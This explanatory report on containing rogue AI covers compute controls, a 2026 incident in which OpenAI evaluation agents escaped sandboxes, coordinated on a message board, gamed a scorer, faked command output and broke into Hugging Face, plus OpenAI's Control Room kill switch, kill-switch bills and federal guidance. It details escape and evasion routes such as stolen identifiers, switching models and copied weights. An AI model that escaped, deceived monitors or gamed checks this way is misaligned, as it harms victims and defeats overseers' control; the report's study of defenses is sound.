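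The number of chips needed for training is also falling. Even at the slow end of the estimates in *The Closing Window*, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 14 in six years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having experts regularly lower the legal thresholds. This could work for some time, but each reduction would bring more universities, small companies and eventually private individuals under surveillance.

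Chips used for training also no longer have to be in one place. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which training across distant machines used about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously needed, with similar results. They conclude that limits on connecting chips may soon become much less useful. A rogue AI that could train on many small sites would avoid the power use and large orders that make a big datacenter easy to notice.

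Smugglers have already evaded export rules on AI chips. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office as saying that reports had identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. These networks had wealthy customers and people who could act in person, which a rogue AI might lack. But an AI with money could buy from the same smugglers, who presumably don't check their buyers closely. American rules also have less effect on chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

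The bill that the senator's office was promoting could help with one cause of this, which is that a supplier loses money by reporting a suspicious customer. It would pay whistleblowers, including the supplier's own employees, 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports on illegal chip exports. The Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House.

### Attacks that still need many chips

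Defenders of compute controls can reply that a small hidden AI is less dangerous than a large one. For now, training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and some attacks may also need a huge number of agents. Suppose that 13 H100s can serve 50 agents at once (an invented figure). A plan that needs 100,000 agents would then require 26,000 chips, which an escaped AI would have great trouble renting or hiding. But one that needs 1,000 agents would require only 260 chips, about a third of the amount that triggers the November 2026 rule.

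The reply is therefore convincing for attacks that depend on scale, such as running thousands of frauds at once or overtaking AI companies in research. It is much weaker against the plan Otto and SammyDMartin imagined, in which one system persuades one person to connect it to a weapon. A long attack is easier to stop than a short one that uses the same number of chips, because licenses can expire and cloud companies can investigate before it ends.

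Chips already in use will become a smaller problem if production keeps growing. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would increase tenfold in two years. If new chips had licenses or location checks from the start of such a period, older chips would provide only a tenth of total compute by the end. Those older chips could still run many copies of a rogue AI, so governments would also need records of where they went. Barnett and colleagues recommend starting international tracking soon, because it will get harder the longer governments wait.

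## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and its shutdown system

A company that runs agents on its own chips can stop them without customer checks or location reports, but it has to know which jobs to stop, and somebody has to decide to stop them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI controlled. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. In November it announced Control Room, a central switch for cutting off its agents.

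### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and one another, but the isolation failed. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software. They reached the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between July 11 and July 13.

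OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board inside the shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, so most did not take part.

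Many of the agents involved had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they went to Hugging Face for solutions. The outside investigators, who had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, think most of the agents wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR notes that agents joined in even though they recognized that this was outside their task.

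In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

Once the attack reached Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running their first commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

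### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of several signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses AI to separate real threats from daily noise in its security data. To investigate, the company had AI agents work through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

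Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The break-in had happened over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day. These repairs may not fully explain why the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents' runs had already stopped early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

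When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not which model or whose. OpenAI read about the attack and, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the company's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own evidence included the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company could easily have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents without the other's records.

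Hugging Face could close the routes into its own systems, but its repairs couldn't protect anyone else. The agents' evaluations continued at OpenAI, and on July 19 agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says this was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the repairs did not drive the agents to a new target. Only OpenAI could stop the agents regardless of what they attacked next.

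### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to do this before July 11. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

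The agents kept using the service so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents got back onto the internet less than 48 hours after the replacement service came online.

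Stopping the run on June 27 would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. Some also ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use, and stopping a run doesn't remove what a model has already learned. But an investigation in June could have exposed the pattern, and OpenAI might then have waited before starting more runs.

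The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of one server.

After stopping the runs, responders also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version of the model still running. The company took ten days from the alert to find everything it wanted to turn off, even though it owned the research environment and faced no legal barrier to acting.

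### Faster alarms and a 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded by greatly expanding its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring finding something concerning.

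A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it.

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to pause under uncertainty. Suppose that pausing a harmless run costs C, letting a harmful one continue costs H, and the chance that an alert is real is p. Pausing costs less on average if

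p > C / (C + H)

If a needless pause costs $100,000 and a break-in costs $10 million (invented figures), the team should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1%, rather than wait until they are fairly sure.

The rule still depends on what responders count as a false alarm. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a security team can easily dismiss a hacking alert as expected test behavior. The staff on call in June may have reasoned this way. Frequent false alarms would also encourage responders to dismiss alerts quickly, and a tired responder can feel "conclusively" sure that an alert is false after checking it for two minutes.

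OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the new message board appeared about 60 hours before the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems, and the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would detect a different one. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged in the same period. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, so it can't settle these questions either.

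An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The June 27 alert gave OpenAI two weeks to act, far more than the extra day the company says the new system would have provided.

Agents may also try to mislead a monitor that reads their records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the METR team evaluated, agents had faked the output of some commands, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators saw were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, and that the agents were very explicit about these attempts in their reasoning. A monitor that can read the reasoning therefore has a good chance of catching such deception. It would have much less chance if a model had learned to keep these plans out of its written reasoning, which is one reason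 to inspect the model's internal activity as well.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model that it was preparing, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools.

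### The September run

In September, OpenAI's monitor reportedly flagged a run and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't end until about two and a half hours later, when somebody stopped it by hand.

| Warning | Response | Time until the response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | None until the service crashed and responders took it offline | 8 days |
| July 5 | Responders took the service offline | Same day |
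| July 19 | Responders began stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| September | A person acknowledged the alert, and somebody later ended the run by hand | About 2.5 hours |

The person who acknowledges an alert may still have to work out whether it is real, find someone with the authority to stop an expensive run, and locate the processes to shut down. Two and a half hours was an improvement on July 19, but it was five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule gives responders to rule out a false alarm. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiments needed 30 to 60 minutes to install each copy of a model. At that speed, an agent could make two to five copies in a row before the run ended.

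The 30-minute rule should shorten the time it takes to decide on a shutdown, and a central switch shortens the time it takes to carry one out. A monitor that could pause a run by itself would shorten both.

OpenAI had already tried automatic pauses on a small scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to a model for long tasks after it took unwanted actions during limited internal use. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review what the model has done. The user can let it continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The agent stays paused while the user decides, but the user wants the task finished and may approve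 actions that a security team wouldn't.

OpenAI said in August that, for large research runs, it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged didn't respond. Such a timer might not have helped in September, because someone did respond. To cover that case, it would have to keep running until someone either declared a false alarm or stopped the run.

### How Control Room works

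OpenAI announced Control Room on November 9, 2026, and said that it already covered the company's research infrastructure. A "job" here means a piece of research work such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and an inference engine is the system that runs a model on the chips. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and links itself to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
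2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with this identifier to an inference engine.
4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission to run, and produces output only if it does.
5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The next time an engine checks that identifier, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

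The job's own code can keep running after this, but it gets no more output from the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that if a job uses several models or engines, the same stop order covers all of them.

The order takes full effect within 35 seconds. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that the delay comes from a cache, which OpenAI needs because its engines handle so many requests. Presumably an engine can reuse a permission for a short time instead of checking again. If a job sends ten requests a second, up to 350 more could get through after the order. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

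Even so, 35 seconds is short compared with the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), that attack involved 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, most of which failed. Spread evenly over five days, that is about 150 actions an hour, which would mean one or two in 35 seconds and more than 350 in the time that the September run continued. But the attack came in bursts, so 35 seconds during a burst could include many more.

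If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. If they let jobs continue instead, an agent could escape control by crashing the service. The July agents had already crashed one of OpenAI's internal services just by using it heavily. But refusing all requests means that a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's research at once. A later section examines this danger of central services.

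### Why OpenAI cuts off model output instead of research code

OpenAI's researchers write and run their own code, and each project may start and stop its programs differently. To end a job through its code, a responder has to understand how that job works and find every process it started. Agents can make this much harder. In July they created their own accounts and programs on OpenAI's machines, so stopping the original job would have left parts of their work running.

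But an agent needs output from a model to decide what to do next. A program it has installed may keep following old instructions, but the agent can't adapt to a blocked route or choose another target without the model. All 1,200 agents on the message board depended on inference engines for this output, regardless of how many sandboxes they were in or what they were attacking. OpenAI can cut every path by guarding the engines. Otherwise, it would have to guard a different point for each program an agent might write.

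With this arrangement, OpenAI also doesn't have to rely on the agent's cooperation. This matters because models have sabotaged their shutdown mechanisms in some tests, as Windows Central reports in *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*.

Cutting off output would probably work better than removing the most important agents. METR estimates that one agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the July message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Although it looks like the kind of leader that a counterterrorism force would pursue, another agent could probably have taken over, because it had itself succeeded the agent that started the board and agents passed assignments among themselves. If responders stopped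 every job that used the same model, none of those agents could take over.

To do this, responders need a complete list of jobs. OpenAI's search in July took until the 29th partly because it had to find scattered copies of the model one at a time. A register that every job must join before it gets any output should make such a search much faster. The register should also allow a more selective response. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its leading models in every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked the jobs individually before letting them resume. It later paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks. With a switch for each job, OpenAI might have been able to stop the dangerous runs and let more of the harmless ones continue.

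Control Room does well on three of the four conditions for a useful chokepoint. Agents need model output at every step, the identifier shows which job each request comes from, and the cutoff takes seconds. It does less well on the fourth, a lack of substitutes. The RSIGym agent reached other models with login credentials it had found. An agent at OpenAI with internet access could likewise use another company's model after Control Room had cut off its own, if it had left a program in place to send the requests. OpenAI therefore still needs to restrict its agents' internet access.

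An agent might also obtain another job's identifier. The July agents collected and shared many credentials, and a stolen identifier could let an agent continue under a job that nobody had ordered to stop. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having each engine confirm that a request comes from the job it names.

### What a stop order can't do

Control Room's 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring system triggers a stop, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If Control Room had existed on June 27, it would have made no difference, because the staff on call didn't want to stop the run. If a monitor takes 30 minutes to issue an alert and responders use their full 30 minutes to consider it, the agent has about an hour and 35 seconds, and removing the last 35 seconds would hardly matter. OpenAI has connected Control Room to its misalignment monitors,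 which could trigger a stop without waiting for a person. How much time this saves depends on how often the company trusts a monitor to do so.

A stop order also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. It doesn't recover stolen data, and credentials that the agent has posted somewhere still work until their owner replaces them. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents installed a program on the company's servers that regularly fetched new commands. Cutting off the model would have ended the supply of new commands, but somebody would still have had to remove the program.

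After an agent is stopped, other agents can use what it left behind. On July 19, agents from a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had stored in OpenAI's software service. They used these to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. Stopping the first agents six days earlier would not have prevented this unless someone had also cleaned up what they had stored.

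Outsiders have little basis for judging how reliable Control Room is. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for it, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. A convincing test would check whether Control Room can stop an agent that tries to keep running, whether it can stop many jobs at once, and what happens if it fails during an emergency. Such tests would matter more if companies were required to keep a working stop function, which lawmakers have begun to consider.

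Control Room covers research, not OpenAI's customer products. HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds* reports that the company says it already runs those products through a more centralized system, which has its own tools for shutting them down quickly.

The most serious limit is that the switch works only on engines that request permission from Control Room. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent copied a model's weights out of the company in July. If one had, whoever held the copy could have run it on an ordinary inference engine not connected to Control Room, and OpenAI's stop order would not have stopped it.

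## Kill-switch bills and official incident guidance

OpenAI built Control Room voluntarily, and nothing requires it to keep the system or requires other companies to build a similar one. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed requiring a shutdown capability by law, and three federal agencies published advice on what to do when agents escape their controls.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

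The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The attack by OpenAI's agents soon became the main argument for the bill, but the bill was not a response to it. The draft text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write rules for covered companies within 90 days of enactment. These companies would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

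A summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu adds the ability to throttle a system, meaning to slow it down. The bill's text only directs DHS to consider requiring throttling, along with other measures such as moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices. It applies only if the company also sells access to the system and earns at least $500 million a year from it. At the prices in Air and colleagues' study, $100 million would rent 10,000 H100s for about three and a half to five and a half months. If training costs fall threefold a year, the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, a system that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and fall below the threshold. DHS could prevent this when it updates the definitions, which it would have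 to do every year.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- An AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

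The last category is extremely broad. It arguably includes a customer-service agent that closes complaints without resolving them because its operator measures closed complaints. The main restraint is that government orders must be proportionate to the incident.

All four categories exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the attack was not a covered incident. DHS could reply that Hugging Face's servers were outside the test, but the text is unclear on this point.

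A company that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the section on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might owe nothing. The bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch beforehand, and it leaves the standards for shutting systems down voluntary.

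U.S. House of Representatives records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it was still under consideration in mid-September, when the House had one week left before a break until after the midterm elections.

### The Emergency Button and Stop Rogue AI bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

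Paul thought an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Lieu and Moran's thresholds address part of Paul's objection. A doctor's prescription software would fall far below them, although the model it relies on might not.

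The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organizations that use agents, but it does not include a kill switch. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would include a continuously updated inventory of all agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer argues that nobody can currently see the agents in their networks or verify who built them, which makes the agents harder to stop. The sponsors announced the bill in early September, but WLRN reported on September 16 that they had not formally introduced it.

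### Who may order a stop

Several other proposals would create emergency powers. The table includes the Frontier Act, as WLRN describes it, and two November proposals covered in Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | When | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | After a covered incident | Introduced July 23 |
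| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When it chooses | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No one | Does not apply | Not formally introduced by September 16 |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, since updated; not law by November 23 |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline released November 19 |
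| California recommendations | State government | An emergency | Governor-elect plans to work on them from January |

The case for leaving the decision to the company is that it will usually know first and understand its own system best. But a company doesn't bear the full cost of a wrong decision. In the earlier example comparing a needless pause with a break-in, pausing made sense whenever the chance of a real incident exceeded about 1%. If nine-tenths of the break-in's cost falls on other people, a company that considers only its own losses won't pause until the chance reaches about 9%.

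Officials don't lose revenue when they stop a model, but they may learn about the problem too late. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, it could have waited until August 4 to tell DHS, three weeks after the attack ended. DHS could act sooner on news reports or its own investigation, but the secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, then determine that a covered incident had occurred. Such a power seems better suited to making a reluctant company keep a system off than to interrupting an attack that lasts hours.

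An official could also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company the president dislikes. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, so DHS would not get access to developers' servers or a switch of its own. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The request wouldn't suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown might easily last a week. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

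Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" require judgment rather than measurement. Whoever holds the power to order a shutdown would have to interpret them under pressure. Lieu and Moran's bill uses more measurable criteria, at least for deaths and damage, but a stop order issued after an AI has killed ten people would come too late to prevent those deaths.

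### When other services depend on the model

If a developer shut down its model, everyone using it would lose it, including hospitals and power companies. Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, says that nobody has defined "what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical".

The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses the harm a shutdown could do to people who rely on the model. DHS would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and a company under an order would have to notify users where practicable. The company could also suspend only one account, which would be enough if investigators knew which account the agent was using. Switching to an earlier version of the model could keep a hospital's software working, but older versions may have the same fault.

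None of this helps a customer who has no fallback. Bureau of AI recommends that organizations document how they would disable each of their important AI systems and what would stop working as a result, then practice disabling them.

### Copies, open models and replacement models

Marlin argues that a kill-switch law "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open models or foreign copies beyond the reach of American orders. The bill's text supports this, since it would not cover a company that published a model's weights but sold no access to it. It would cover a criminal gang running a downloaded copy only if the gang had a $500 million business selling access to others. DHS must consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, but a wider definition wouldn't give developers control over files that other people already have.

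On August 6, Lieu argued that Congress should pass the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Only their developers can run these models, so a duty on developers does cover them. Semafor points out that a clever model might resist by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. Under the bill, evidence of any of these could justify an order, although the order would not reach the copies.

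An agent can also switch models, so cutting its link to one may not stop it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice in August on cutting that link, which is also where OpenAI placed its switch. An agent's "harness" is the software that gives the model its memory and tools. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says that if OpenAI cuts off a harness, it can connect to a model from Anthropic, then one from Google, then a Chinese one. He says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, and that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it.

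That conclusion goes too far for models that companies sell as a service. A harness needs an account with each company, and the companies could warn one another about the harness. Lieu and Moran's bill requires covered companies to be able to suspend a pattern of use that DHS has identified, so in principle DHS could send the same description to all of them. But the bill has no procedure for doing this quickly, and the harness could still switch to an open model on hardware that no provider controls.

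### The October guidance

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence" only because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains.

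The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The AI is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The National Law Review adds that unauthorized payments and messages to outsiders can count even if the agent does no hacking. A near-miss is an event that presented an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident.

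"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did. If an agent obeys commands that somebody hid in a web page, that is not a control incident. This distinction is useful for research into why models misbehave, but responders can't always make it in time, as the Alibaba case showed. A team that waited to classify an incident before stopping the agent would lose critical time.

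The practices fall into five phases:

| Phase | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and procedures ready. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyze evidence. 6. Shut down the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Confirm and strengthen containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

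The agencies advise companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They single out copying the model's weights and finding unmonitored inference as two ways an agent might keep operating after its operator intervenes.

Under Practice 6, which covers the shutdown, a company should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents, and revoke any credentials the agents accessed. It should also rebuild compromised systems and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. OpenAI's experience in July supports this emphasis on cleanup, because agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

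Under practice 7, the company should check that its monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work before restarting. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. At OpenAI in July, a replay might have exposed the weakness in the replacement software service before evaluations resumed, if the testers had also let the agents look for new ways out.

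If the incident happened during training, the company should also avoid recovering in a way that makes later misbehavior harder to detect. For instance, a model that loses reward for mentioning a forbidden message board in its reasoning might learn to use one without mentioning it.

These practices are voluntary, but contributors to The National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A company that ignored them could then have trouble defending itself in court.

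### The organizations that agents attack

Most of the guidance is for the companies whose agents cause incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga complains that this leaves out the victims. The complaint is fair, although Mitiga sells security services to potential victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organizations was training or evaluating such an agent at the time.

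Part of this is fairly well justified, because the July attack was an intrusion from Hugging Face's point of view, and existing guidance on intrusions applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI. The agencies also tell developers to notify organizations whose systems their agents compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organizations' responders. ExecutiveGov reports that later phases of the work may address agentic AI further.

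But a victim may hear about the attack too late to investigate it, because many organizations delete their logs after 90 days. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The developer's cleanup also covers only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel any access that the agent obtained in the victim's systems.

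After an emergency order, the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to notify the operators and users of its AI, but not the organizations the AI had attacked. The company's incident report would go to DHS, and any nonpublic information in it would be exempt from public records requests.

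## Stopping a system that has already spread

Even a developer that obeys a stop order can't turn off copies of its model on other people's machines. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe.

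Vermeer looked for measures with global reach that the United States could start quickly without waiting for other countries. He examined three: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the Internet, and specialized AI that would fight the rogue one. He excluded power cuts to particular datacenters because their effect is local, and strikes on power plants because he doubted they could work globally.

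He also had in mind an AI that can keep running without human maintainers. No current system could do this, since people still operate the power plants and replace broken chips. Stopping the AI he had in mind is therefore much harder than stopping an agent hiding on a few stolen servers.

### A nuclear pulse from space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter. A one-centimeter piece of metal would pick up about 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer cables collect more energy.

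Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts its strength tenfold, which would reduce those 500 volts to about 50. Vermeer thinks the construction of large computing sites, the most likely targets, may shield them especially well. Only setting off a real pulse would show how many machines would survive.

The pulse from one explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but only about 100,000 of them would get more than 75% of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. An AI with copies on several continents might use these gaps to move its work.

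A slower part of the same pulse can wreck power lines and transformers. The resulting blackout could stop an AI even if its chips survived, but it would also leave people without the electricity they needed to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate.

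Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If defenders know which datacenters the AI is using, they would do better to cut the power there.

### Turning off the Internet

Shutting down the Internet is meant to stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt a shutdown, which a government could combine.

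One way to shut down the Internet is through the system that directs its traffic. The Internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, which announce to neighboring networks the addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, almost the entire Internet would become unreachable. Another way is to attack the directory that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. This directory has 13 root servers at the top, run by 12 organizations. A third way is to disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic.

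| Method | What the United States would need | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the backbone routes | Control of nearly all the largest backbone companies at once, most of them probably foreign | Routes through smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the root servers | Control of 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States | Numerical addresses, and saved copies of the directory |
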